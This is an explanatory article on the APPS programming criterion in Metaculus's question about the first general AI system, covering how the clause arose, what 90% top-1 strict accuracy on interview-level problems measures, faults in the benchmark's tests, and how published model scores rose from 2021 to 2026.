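# The APPS coding criterion in Metaculus's question on the first general AI system

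## The Metaculus question and how a coding test became part of it

Metaculus is a website where users forecast the probabilities or dates of future events. The site combines their forecasts into what it calls the community prediction. On 23 August 2020, the forecaster Matthew Barnett opened the question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Forecasters often call it the strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) question to distinguish it from an older and easier question about "weakly general" AI. It was still open in early December 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters and 685 comments.

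People disagree about what would count as general intelligence in a machine, but a forecasting question needs an answer that outsiders can check. Barnett's question therefore uses a checklist and resolves when a single system can do four things, including writing computer programs. The test of that ability is APPS, the Automated Programming Progress Standard, a collection of 10,000 Python problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a test for language models.

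### The four criteria

The prediction-market site Manifold copied the criteria in full into its market *When will the first general AI system be devised* so that its users could trade on the same outcome.

The first is a Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell a machine from human participants. It lasts two hours, and the participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text. It must be adversarial, which means the judges are told to ask difficult questions and to unmask the machine. The system has to pass "reliably", but one successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test is well designed.

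The second criterion requires the system, given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions, to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or do something equivalent, without human help. One demonstration is enough here too.

The third criterion is academic and professional knowledge. The system must average at least 90% on a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 subjects.

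The fourth criterion is "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0% on interview-level problems" in APPS. Interview level is the middle of the benchmark's three difficulty levels. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the submitted program passes every test, and "top-1" means the system gets one attempt per problem.

Some of these criteria require much more judgement than others. Someone has to decide whether a Turing test was well designed and whether a robot's work on another kit is "sufficiently similar" to building the Ferrari. The MMLU and APPS clauses each name a dataset and a required score. Neither clause provides for substitutes, so a high score on a newer, harder programming test does not meet the APPS criterion as written.

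All four abilities must belong to one "unified" system. Barnett's text gives the example of a system that can explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task, or report on its progress and name the objects in front of it while it builds the model. The requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, each built for one test, so a company could not satisfy the question by putting a coding model, a chatbot and an assembly robot under one brand name. It is less clear how closely the parts must be joined. A general model that calls on a separate controller for its robot arm might or might not count as unified.

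### Three ways to resolve

The question resolves on whichever of three events comes first: a direct demonstration of a system that achieves all of the criteria, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can satisfy them, or a majority vote by a special committee of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith.

Neither the developers' statement nor the committee vote requires a published APPS score. A developer could say that its system would clear 90% without releasing a result, and two of the three committee members could reach the same view from the system's record on other programming work. Laboratories choose which benchmarks to report, and if they stop reporting APPS scores, the criterion could still be met, but outsiders would find it harder to verify. The wording also allows a committee to read the clause literally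 and ask someone to run the test.

The question resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities. If a company described a system in one year and the committee accepted it two years later, Metaculus would score forecasts against the earlier year.

### The weakly general AI question

Much of Barnett's wording follows an older Metaculus question, which a user named Anthony opened on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its text. It too has four criteria and a demand for one unified system, and the paragraph explaining "unified" is nearly the same in both questions, with different examples. The tests themselves are easier:

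- The system must be able to pass, reliably, a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in an annual chatbot competition.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense.
- On the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, it must reach the 75th percentile of human students. It works from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
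- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The older question includes no programming test. One likely reason is that its tasks are supposed to be "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", and most graduates cannot write a program that finds the shortest path through a graph. Barnett's question requires only that "at least some humans" can do each task. That looser standard allows both interview-level programming and building an elaborate scale model.

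The two questions also use the expert panel differently. In the older one, the author and two experts vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. In Barnett's, a vote can resolve the question without such a dispute.

By October 2020 some forecasters were unhappy with the older question. In the comments on Linch's (2020) forum post, *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, the user matthew.vandermerwe pointed out that the question's criteria were far from the usual meanings of AGI, and wondered how many forecasters had read them. At that time the question still used its four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". In the later copy, the same tests define only an "AI system", and the headline includes the word "weakly". Another commenter, jacobpfau, agreed with the complaint and mentioned helping with "Matt Barnett's new question", which was still open for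 feedback. That was probably the general AI question, and if so, Barnett was taking suggestions some weeks after it opened.

A criterion that relies on an outside test can become harder to look up when the test ends. The older question uses the Loebner standard, but the organisers no longer run the competition, so anyone who wants to know what the standard involved has to consult archived web pages. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post, argues that this standard is the hardest of the question's four because it is the only adversarial one.

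### When the coding clause arrived

The APPS clause cannot have been in the question when Barnett opened it in August 2020, because Hendrycks and Basart put the first version of their paper online nine months later, on 20 May 2021. The MMLU clause cannot be original either, at least in its present form, because the MMLU paper dates from September 2020. The Ferrari clause may also have been written later, since it specifies a "circa-2021" model, which would be a strange phrase to use in August 2020.

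Parts of the revision survive in a forum discussion, where the Turing test and Ferrari clauses appear as proposals under the words "Change the first criterion to" and "Change the second criterion to". The Ferrari proposal is the same as the later text, but the Turing test proposal differs slightly. It refers to "a computer" passing the test where the later version has "an AI", and it does not yet give Metaculus's administrators the final decision on whether the test was well designed. This suggests that the list was due for a general overhaul around 2021, with APPS as one of several new parts.

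The latest possible date for the change is harder to fix. A separate Metaculus question, which asks when an AI will solve more than 80% of the problems at the hardest of the three APPS levels, opened on 18 June 2021, four weeks after the paper. This shows that Metaculus users were interested in the benchmark by then, but not that the general AI question had changed. The APPS clause was certainly in place when a forum post on definitions of AGI copied Barnett's criteria, including the explanation of top-1 accuracy, under the label *Barnettian AGI*. The post treats PaLM and Gato, two Google and DeepMind models from the spring of 2022, as current news. So the change most likely came between May 2021 and some point in 2022, and the "circa-2021" in the Ferrari clause makes the earlier part of that range more likely.

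No copy of the August 2020 criteria is known, nor is any statement by Barnett explaining the choice of APPS. Barnett replied to the forum post, but only to say that this definition of AGI was out of date and to recommend a newer question. Any account of the motive is therefore an inference from what the benchmark offered in 2021.

### What APPS offered in 2021

APPS offered a way to grade programs without human judges. Every problem comes with test cases, which pair inputs with correct outputs, and a computer can run a submitted program against them. Earlier research had often relied on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference text, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that BLEU sometimes moved in the opposite direction to correctness. A pass mark that a computer can check had an obvious appeal for a question that might stay open for decades and has two other criteria that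 depend on opinion.

The tasks also resembled those that people face. Hendrycks and colleagues took their problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, kept the descriptions in ordinary English, and compared the grading to the way companies assess job candidates. They argued that a system that did well would have to interpret varied instructions and understand what the person wanted, as well as know the programming language. On that view, coding is evidence of a broader ability, which suits a question about generality. The argument is weaker than it looks, because competitive programming problems are short and self-contained, with a definite right answer, and a system could become very good at them while remaining poor at much of what programmers do all day.

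APPS was also hard for the models of the time. None of those in the 2021 paper solved even 1% of the interview-level problems. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that it had become difficult to find tests on which models did much worse than people, and that scores on tests of common sense were rising fast. The older Metaculus question uses one such test, the Winograd schemas. A criterion that models were about to meet would have added nothing to a question about strong AI, but a threshold of 90% on APPS looked far off in the summer of 2021.

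Barnett may also have chosen APPS partly because he already knew MMLU. Hendrycks is the first author of both, and anyone who had followed MMLU closely enough to write it into a forecasting question was likely to hear of APPS. The question's clauses on the two benchmarks both set a 90% threshold on a public dataset. But Barnett may have adopted both benchmarks in a single revision, in which case neither led to the other.

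The choice of the middle level fits the same reasoning. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, would have been a weak test of whether a system could match skilled people. Competition problems can be as hard as those in international olympiads, which few professional programmers could solve.

### Edits since then

Metaculus has changed the text of this question while it was open. In the copy on Manifold, the MMLU clause requires at least 75% accuracy in every task and a mean of at least 90% across all tasks. On 15 March 2026, the Metaculus page required only the mean. A system that averaged 93% but scored 70% in one subject would fail under the old wording and pass under the new. Manifold commits its market to the same criteria as Metaculus, so traders who relied on the copied text would have been using a stricter rule than the current one.

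At least the link in the Ferrari clause has changed. By March 2026 it led to a copy of the model-maker's website archived on 9 January 2025, so somebody edited the clause on or after that day. It is unknown whether the MMLU requirement changed at the same time.

The APPS clause shows no sign of a similar change. The explanation of top-1 accuracy is the same on Manifold as in the forum post on definitions of AGI, and in March 2026 the fourth criterion on Metaculus still began "Able to get top-1". But an edit to the threshold or the difficulty level would take only a few words, and Metaculus has already relaxed one benchmark requirement, the one for MMLU, while people were forecasting.

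## What 90% top-1 strict accuracy on interview-level problems measures

On the usual reading of the coding criterion, a system has to write working programs for 2,700 of 3,000 problems, with one submission per problem. How well that score measures real programming ability depends on the problems, the quality of the tests and the rules for running them.

### The problems

Hendrycks and Basart drew problems from sites including Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis, Codewars and LeetCode. They left out problems that needed an image and removed near-duplicates. The problem descriptions average 293 words, and the dataset includes 131,777 test cases and 232,421 human-written solutions. The 10,000 problems are split evenly between training and testing models.

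| Level | Kattis difficulty | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | below 3 | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | 3 to 5 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition | above 5 | 361 | 1,000 |

Each website rates difficulty on its own scale, and Hendrycks and Basart converted these ratings into three levels, giving the Kattis cut-offs as an example. They compare the middle level to questions in technical job interviews, such as problems about trees and graphs, but the label is based on the websites' ratings, not a survey of what employers ask.

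The problems come in two formats. In the standard input format, the program reads text and prints an answer. In the call-based format, the problem usually supplies the first line of a function, and the grader calls that function and checks its return value. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis on training models to repair their own programs, counts only 38 call-based problems among the 5,000 in the test half.

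In one short interview-level problem, Mahmoud and Ehab take turns subtracting from a whole number *n*, which can be as large as a billion. Mahmoud goes first and must subtract an even number, while Ehab must subtract an odd one. Neither may subtract more than is left, and a player who cannot move loses. The program must read *n* and print the name of the player who wins if both play perfectly.

If *n* is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and Ehab has no move. If *n* is odd, Mahmoud can only subtract an even number, so an odd number remains and Ehab subtracts all of it. (When *n* is 1, Mahmoud cannot move.) The solution only has to check whether *n* is even, which takes about five lines of Python. The hard part is noticing this, because a program that explored every possible game would take too long for large *n*.

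### Test case average and strict accuracy

Hendrycks and Basart defined two scores. Let *M* be the number of problems and *t<sub>i</sub>* the number of tests for problem *i*. The result of test *j* on that problem, *r<sub>i,j</sub>*, is 1 if the program's output matches the expected output and 0 if it does not. The test case average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{r_{i,1}+r_{i,2}+\cdots+r_{i,t_i}}{t_i}$$

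and strict accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_{i,1}\times r_{i,2}\times\cdots\times r_{i,t_i}$$

Strict accuracy differs from test case average only in that it multiplies the test results for each problem instead of averaging them, so a single failed test gives the problem a score of zero. Suppose a model attempts four problems with ten tests each, and its programs pass 10, 9, 9 and 8 tests. Its test case average is 90%, but its strict accuracy is 25%, because only one program passed all ten tests.

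The Metaculus question uses strict accuracy, the harsher score. Problems in the test half of APPS have 21.2 tests on average. If each problem had 21 tests and a model's errors were independent, the model would have to pass about 99.5% of all tests to reach 90% strict accuracy. The required pass rate is actually lower because errors cluster, since a program that uses the wrong method fails many tests at once.

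### One submission per problem

The full text of the clause, which Manifold reproduces, distinguishes top-1 accuracy from top-k accuracy, where a model produces *k* programs for each problem and gets credit for the best one. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would score 30% on top-1. With ten independent attempts per problem, it would solve 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%, and would appear to pass the 90% threshold easily.

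Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that misunderstands a problem once is likely to do so again. Even so, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports that a small model's score on CodeContests, a similar dataset, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

Many papers report "pass@k" instead of top-k. Researchers generate *N* programs for each problem, count the number *C* that pass, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* programs contains at least one of them:

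$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Researchers then average this over all problems. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to *C*/*N*, the share of programs that pass. A published pass@1 score is therefore an estimate of top-1 accuracy, even if the researchers generated hundreds of programs to calculate it.

### Wrong programs that pass

A false positive is a wrong program that passes all the tests. The game problem has only two possible answers, so a program that always prints "Mahmoud" would be a false positive if every test used an even number.

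Some test problems had only two or three tests, so Hendrycks and Basart checked by hand every such problem that GPT-Neo, one of the models in their paper, had passed. Of the 12 programs that passed two-test problems, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three-test problems. They put the false positive rate below 1% because they divided these false positives by the number of wrong programs, not by the number of passes. GPT-Neo correctly solved 4 of the 890 two-test problems, and 8 of its 886 wrong programs passed, which is 0.9%.

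Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, reported that 60% of apparent successes on APPS were false positives, programs that passed the tests but were wrong. They had one of their smaller models write 10,000 programs per problem, then inspected one passing program for each of 50 problems it had apparently solved. The rate was 70% when they also counted programs that were correct but too slow. Measured as a share of apparent successes, the rate for the two-test problems in the original paper was 8 in 12, or 67%, so the two groups' results are much closer than their headline figures.

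The share of a model's passes that are false depends on how good the model is. If a model truly solves a share *p* of the problems and a share *f* of its wrong programs pass, then the false share of its passes is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). An *f* of 0.9% makes two thirds of passes false for a model that solves 0.45% of problems, but only one in a thousand for a model that solves 90%. The 60% estimate is a good reason to distrust the low scores of early models, but it does not mean that most of a strong model's passes would be false.

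However, *f* is probably higher for strong models than for weak ones. GPT-Neo's programs for interview-level problems passed only about a tenth of the tests, so most of the programs were easy to reject. A better model's mistakes are more likely to involve rare cases that few tests cover. Li and colleagues point out that having many tests does not always help, because several may check much the same thing. Codeforces also truncates tests longer than about 400 characters when it displays them, so datasets copied from the site tend to lack the large inputs that expose slow programs.

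### Correct programs that fail

Hendrycks and Basart assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, because the tests came from websites with many users. This is reasonable for the original websites, but copying a problem into a dataset can introduce new faults.

Some problems have more than one right answer. One example in Hendrycks and Basart's paper asks for a colouring of the edges of a tree that uses as few colours as possible. Swapping two of the colours gives another correct answer, but the formula for strict accuracy compares the program's output with a single stored answer. Unless the grader has a special rule for such problems, it will reject correct programs.

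Later audits found several kinds of faults. *Dr. Boot* reports that the first human-written solution passed the tests for only 93.28% of the training problems. Some of the remaining solutions may be wrong or may have failed because of how the grader ran them, so the result does not show that 6.72% of the problems are broken. The figure also covers only the training half, which the criterion does not normally involve.

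Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, checked the whole dataset and found missing inputs and outputs, reference solutions that would not run, and solutions whose output did not match the tests. They corrected some problems and dropped others. Some of the corrections were to the expected output of tests, which a correct program would have failed before the change. The cleaned version, APPS+, keeps 7,456 of the 10,000 problems, including 4,020 of the 5,000 at interview level. The fifth of interview-level problems that were dropped is not a false negative rate, because a problem can lack a working reference solution and still have good tests.

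Nobody appears to have published a false negative rate for the 3,000 interview-level test problems, and adding stronger tests would not easily produce one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs, written for a different set of problems, that had passed weak tests but failed stronger ones. As the auditors refined their rules, the share they could confirm as wrong fell from 69% to 48%, partly because some of the stronger tests rejected correct code.

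### How faulty tests limit the score

The two kinds of error pull the score in opposite directions. Suppose that a share *b* of problems have tests that reject every correct program, and that no wrong program passes those tests either. On the remaining problems, a share *f* of wrong programs pass. A model whose true accuracy is *p* then has an expected score of

$$(1-b)\,\bigl(p + (1-p)f\bigr)$$

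A perfect programmer has a *p* of 1 and scores 1 − *b*, which is below 90% if more than 10% of the problems are broken in this way. The next table gives the true accuracy a model would need to score 90%. The values of *b* and *f* are illustrative, not measurements of APPS.

| Broken problems (*b*) | No wrong programs pass | 10% of wrong programs pass | 50% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
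| 0% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| 8% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| 12% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Near the threshold, broken problems affect a model's score more than lenient tests do. A strong model gets few problems wrong, so lenient tests can add little to its score, but it loses points on broken problems even when its solutions are right. The criterion could therefore be considerably harder to meet than it looks, and if *b* is above 10%, it could be impossible for any system that solves the problems honestly.

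### Contamination

A model might avoid that limit if its developers, dishonestly or carelessly, trained it on the test problems. The problems, tests and human-written solutions have been public since 2021, and most of the problems were on the web before that. A model that saw them in training could reproduce a known solution instead of working one out. On a problem with several right answers, it might even do better than a model that reasons from scratch, because a memorised solution is more likely to print the stored answer.

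Hendrycks and Basart removed code from GPT-2's training data if it seemed to come from programming exercises, but GPT-Neo's data had no such filter. They argued that memorisation could not explain all of the results, because models did worse on harder problems and pure memorisation should have produced similar scores at every level. But easy problems have short solutions that many people post online, so they may also be the easiest to memorise. The game between Mahmoud and Ehab was the only interview-level problem that GPT-3 solved, and Hendrycks and Basart accepted that GPT-3 might have memorised or guessed the answer.

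The APPS clause has no rule against contamination, whereas the SAT clause in the older question about weakly general AI limits the training data. Taken literally, the APPS clause would let a system train on all 3,000 test problems, though its score would then be poor evidence of the ability the question is meant to test. Li and colleagues dealt with this in CodeContests by using only test problems published after all of the training data. That is impossible for APPS because its problems are fixed and date from 2021 or earlier.

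### What the wording does not settle

The clause does not specify whether an AI system may run its code before submitting it, as programmers usually do, or fix its program after a failure. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* has one model write tests to find bugs in another model's program. On APPS, 17.1% of the valid tests in that 2026 paper exposed an error. Such a system may write several versions of a program but still submit only one.

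The most sensible dividing line is whether the system learns anything from the hidden tests. Li and colleagues applied this rule to their own scores. A system could generate many programs and choose among them using the examples in the problem description, but not the tests that decide the result. The original paper also gives some support to a permissive reading, because its top-1 scores came from beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel and ranks them by probability. The model therefore considered more than one program before making its one submission.

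Examples in the problem description are not always reliable. When *Dr. Boot* tested the first human-written solutions for the training problems on examples extracted from the descriptions, only 61.26% passed. A system that relied on such examples could "repair" a program that was already correct.

The grading software also affects the score. *RLTF* (2023) reports that some crashes in a submitted program could freeze the published APPS grader, which required a change to the code. Li and colleagues set a time limit of three seconds per test, while Inspect Evals' *APPS*, a version of the benchmark in the UK AI Security Institute's collection, stops a run after 120 seconds. One APPS problem is to find how many years remain until the next year with at most one non-zero digit. Starting from the year 100,000,001, a program that checked each year in turn would need about 100 million steps, so it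 would probably fail under the three-second limit but might pass under the longer one.

Researchers also save money by using only some of the problems. Inspect Evals reports scores from random samples of 50 per level. A system that truly scores 90% would usually get between 82% and 98% on such a sample, so 45 correct answers out of 50 would be weak evidence that it had met the criterion. On 3,000 problems, its score would usually be within about one percentage point of 90%.

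A high score on a cleaned version would not strictly count, since the clause allows no substitutes for APPS. Two unrelated datasets share the name APPS+. The one from Dou and colleagues removes faulty problems but has only about three tests per problem. The one in *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,977 of the training problems, with an average of 184 tests each.

Even the figure of 3,000 problems is a convention, because the clause refers to "interview-level problems found in the APPS benchmark" and does not specify the test half. If the training half were included, a system would need 4,500 correct programs out of 5,000. The training half would supply 2,000 of those problems, with only about five tests each, and developers are free to train on them.

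## How model scores on APPS rose from 2021 to 2026

The best published score on interview-level problems rose from below 1% in May 2021 to 80.4% in March 2026. The 2021 score covers all 3,000 test problems at that level, while the 2026 score covers only about 46 and comes from a system that plans, tests and repairs its programs before submitting one. No known published score on interview-level problems reaches 90%, the threshold in the general AI question. The lack of such a score is weak evidence about the strongest current models, because hardly anyone has published APPS scores for them. Their ability has to be judged from other programming tests.

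### Scores on the full test set

Hendrycks and Basart tested four models in 2021. GPT-3, by far the largest, solved one of the 3,000 interview-level problems, or 0.03%. It saw only two worked examples before each problem, while the other models had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the training half of APPS. GPT-Neo solved 17 problems (0.57%) and the larger of the two GPT-2 models solved 21 (0.70%), a difference too small to say much about which model was better. About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's.

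OpenAI's Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on public code, did no better with a single attempt. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), it scored 0.14% without fine-tuning on APPS. When it wrote 1,000 programs per problem, at least one passed for 3.70% of the problems. The researchers also discarded programs that failed the examples in each problem description and submitted one of the rest. This raised the score from 0.14% to 2.64% without using the hidden tests.

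Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, but published no top-1 score for it. With five unfiltered attempts per problem, it solved 5.24% of interview problems and, oddly, 7.06% of competition problems. Weak tests are a likely reason, because many of the problems with only two tests were ones that Hendrycks and Basart had added to make up for a shortage of competition problems. When the model chose its five submissions from 50,000 programs, it solved 9.66% of interview problems.

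Two papers from July 2022 show how much the choice of model mattered. *CodeRL* trained a 770-million-parameter model with rewards for passing tests and reported a record 2.69% across all three levels, with 1.86% at interview level. *CodeT* used code-davinci-002, a later Codex model, and got 5.1% at interview level with no fine-tuning on APPS. It raised that score to 8.1% by having the model write its own tests and choosing among 50 programs by looking for groups that passed the same tests. At least one of the 50 programs was correct for 23.0% of the problems, so the method often failed to pick a correct program when the model had written one.

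By October 2023, GPT-3.5 solved 19.42% of the interview-level problems with one program each, nearly four times the score of code-davinci-002 fifteen months earlier. *CodeChain* (2023) raised this to 28.11% by having GPT-3.5 write 20 programs per problem, pick out useful functions, and reuse them in up to five rounds of revision. Filtering the results with model-written tests brought the score to 32.96%. These are the latest known interview-level scores on the full test set.

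### Higher scores from small samples

*CodeChain* is also the source of a much higher figure for GPT-4. A survey of coding methods, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), lists GPT-4 with CodeChain at 55.0% on interview-level problems and 61.5% overall. These scores fit a sample of 20 problems (14 introductory, three interview and three competition) that *CodeChain* used to compare its method with an earlier one. On the full test set, the listed scores for the three levels would average about 52%.

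The 55.0% therefore comes from three problems. GPT-4 scored 18.33% on the same three without CodeChain, the same as GPT-3.5. With so few problems, the result is almost no evidence of how GPT-4 would have done on 3,000. In a related mistake, the survey puts GPT-3.5's full-set scores for each level next to an overall score from the 20-problem sample.

The highest known interview-level score has a similar but less severe weakness. It comes from *SEMAG* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built around the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The system first writes a program directly. If that program fails the examples in the problem description, the system drafts a plan, checks it step by step and tries again. If the new program also fails, the system adds print statements to track the variables and uses the output to find errors. When debugging stalls, several copies of the model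 propose alternatives and another copy chooses between them.

SEMAG scored 80.4% at interview level. The best earlier method, using the same GPT-4o model, scored 65.2%. Peng and colleagues used 139 APPS problems, and their percentages exactly match 42 correct out of 47 introductory problems, 37 out of 46 interview problems and 15 out of 46 competition problems. The total, 94 out of 139, matches their reported overall score of 67.6%. With 46 interview problems, the margin of error on the interview score is roughly 11 percentage points either way. The system's true rate at that level could plausibly be from the high 60s to almost 90%.

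SEMAG's score may also reflect contamination, because its planning component can use a search engine and may have found published solutions to some of the problems.

Anthropic's 70.2% for Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, is harder to interpret because the results table in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) doesn't give the difficulty level or the metric. There is some reason to doubt that the score is strict accuracy across all levels. GPT-4o on its own solved only 47.5% of the APPS problems in the SEMAG sample, even though it scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises (90.2% against 84.9%, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*). The 70.2% could be a score for introductory problems or a test case average, so it does not belong in a list of interview-level results.

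The table gives the main results that do. Every score is strict accuracy.

| Date | Model | Problems | Programs scored | Help | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | GPT-3 | 3,000 | 1 | Two worked examples | 0.03% | Hendrycks and Basart |
| May 2021 | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 3,000 | 1 | Fine-tuning | 0.57% | Hendrycks and Basart |
| May 2021 | GPT-2 1.5B | 3,000 | 1 | Fine-tuning | 0.70% | Hendrycks and Basart |
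| July 2021 | Codex 12B | 3,000 | 1 (pass@1) | One input-output example | 0.14% | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* |
| July 2021 | Codex 12B | 3,000 | 1, chosen from 1,000 | Example tests | 2.64% | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* |
| March 2022 | AlphaCode 1B | 3,000 | Best of 5 | Fine-tuning | 5.24% | Li and colleagues |
| March 2022 | AlphaCode 1B | 3,000 | Best of 5, chosen from 50,000 | Fine-tuning, example tests | 9.66% | Li and colleagues |
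| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 3,000 | 1 (pass@1) | None | 5.1% | *CodeT* |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 3,000 | 1, chosen from 50 | Model-written tests | 8.1% | *CodeT* |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 3,000 | 1 (pass@1) | None | 19.42% | *CodeChain* |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 3,000 | 1 (pass@1) | Example tests, rounds of revision | 28.11% | *CodeChain* |
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 3 | 1 (pass@1) | Example tests, rounds of revision | 55.0% | *CodeChain* |
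| March 2026 | GPT-4o | About 46 | 1 (pass@1) | Planning, repair, debate | 80.4% | Peng and colleagues |

### Why the scores do not form a single trend

The scores in the table reflect both better models and more elaborate ways of using them. The clearest comparison is between models that wrote one program per problem on the full set with little or no help, and the last such result is GPT-3.5's in 2023. Most of the later rise comes from tests on small samples of problems and from systems that checked their own work.

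Even results for a single model can be hard to compare. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* lists overall APPS scores for GPT-3.5 that range from 18.7% to 35.7%, depending on the method. The lowest score came from a technique in which the model debugs its own programs, yet GPT-3.5 scored 22.33% with no help in the CodeChain experiments. The gap is more likely due to different problems, prompts or grading software than to debugging making the model worse. The survey warns about such differences and notes that most papers give no margin of error.

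Scores also depend on the tests used. For the same GPT-3.5 methods, the survey lists scores on APPS-ET, a version of APPS with many more tests per problem. The best method's score fell from 35.7% to 10.3%, and another's fell from 22.0% to 7.7%. Some of the extra tests may reject correct programs, but drops this large suggest that many of the original passes were false positives.

One listing above 90% comes from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. It gives 91.2% as the best pass@1 score for "APPS", with no difficulty level, sample size or model. Its separate entry for the interview level, which is the level relevant to the criterion, still lists the 2021 Codex result of 2.64% as the best score and so omits five years of progress. The site is therefore a poor basis for deciding that a system has met the criterion.

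### Why developers stopped reporting APPS

Anthropic's June 2024 addendum compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with rival models on HumanEval but gave no APPS score. It also described a newer kind of coding test, in which the model can repeatedly run its code and correct itself. Academic researchers still use APPS to compare methods, usually on older or cheaper models, but the large developers have mostly switched to other benchmarks.

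No developer is known to have explained the change, but several reasons are plausible. APPS problems are old and public, which makes contamination hard to rule out, and the tests have known faults. LiveCodeBench avoids much of the contamination by using recent contest problems. Peng and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench problems that were newer than their models' training data.

Developers also wanted to measure work more like a programmer's job. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix reported problems in existing Python projects, so customers can learn more from its scores than from scores on self-contained puzzles. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a best score of 80.9% for 2025, up from 55.0% when its forecasters made their predictions.

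### What newer tests show about current models

LiveCodeBench scores allow a rough estimate of how newer models would do on APPS. In the SEMAG experiments, GPT-4o on its own solved 46.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems and 47.5% of the APPS problems, so the two samples were about equally hard for it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LiveCodeBench. The 2025 survey lists 41.3% for GPT-4o and 69.5% for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, when both used a method called PlanSearch. With another method, which generates and compares several programs, o1-mini scored 85.3%. The versions of LiveCodeBench may differ, but a similar improvement on APPS would have brought interview-level scores close to 90% well before 2026.

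Those models still failed most of the harder, competition-level problems in the *OJBench* benchmark (2025). With one Python program per problem, o1-mini solved 21.61% and its successor, o3-mini, solved 31.79%.

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers. On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.06%. Hendrycks and Basart put olympiad problems in the hardest level of APPS, one above the level that Metaculus's question uses.

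An olympiad score differs from top-1 accuracy because contestants at the real event can submit more than once. Even so, models that solve every olympiad problem can very likely write correct programs for more than 90% of interview-level problems. The main uncertainty about an official run is whether faulty tests would reject too many correct programs.

Cost is unlikely to prevent such a run. Vals AI lists an average cost of $6.50 per test for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 3,000 problems would cost about $19,500, and interview-level problems should be cheaper than olympiad ones. The score is probably missing because of a lack of interest in the benchmark.

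### Two Metaculus questions about APPS

Metaculus has already had trouble with a question that depends on published APPS scores. The question, which opened on 20 August 2022 and attracted 43 forecasters, asked for the best top-1 score on introductory problems in each year from 2022 to 2025.

For what appears to be the 2022 part, the median forecast was 11.9%. That was much too pessimistic judged against the published research, since *CodeT* had reported 27.2% a month before the question opened. The forecast looks too optimistic against the result Metaculus recorded, 7.08%, which was the introductory-level score of the CodeRL model. Whoever resolved the question either missed the *CodeT* score or had a reason to exclude it.

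The forecast for the next part, apparently for 2023, was more accurate. The median forecast was 42.5%, and Metaculus recorded a result of 54.5%, which matches the score for GPT-3.5 with CodeChain. That was just inside the middle half of the forecast, which ran from 32.9% to 54.6%.

In March 2025, the community prediction for the final part was 91.6%. Forecasting closed on 29 September 2025, and the question was due to resolve on 31 December. Metaculus still listed it as waiting to be resolved on 4 June 2026, more than five months after the due date, probably because few people were publishing the scores needed to settle it.

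Matthew Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved more smoothly. It concerned a set of mathematics problems that Hendrycks had also helped to create, and developers still reported scores on MATH. The community prediction was 95%, the result was 94.8%, and the question resolved on the day it closed, 1 January 2025.

The other APPS question is about when an AI will solve more than 80% of competition-level problems on its first try. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 5 April 2027. By October it was 26 May 2027, according to a list of related questions beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024* (2024). The question was still open then, and no later forecast is known.

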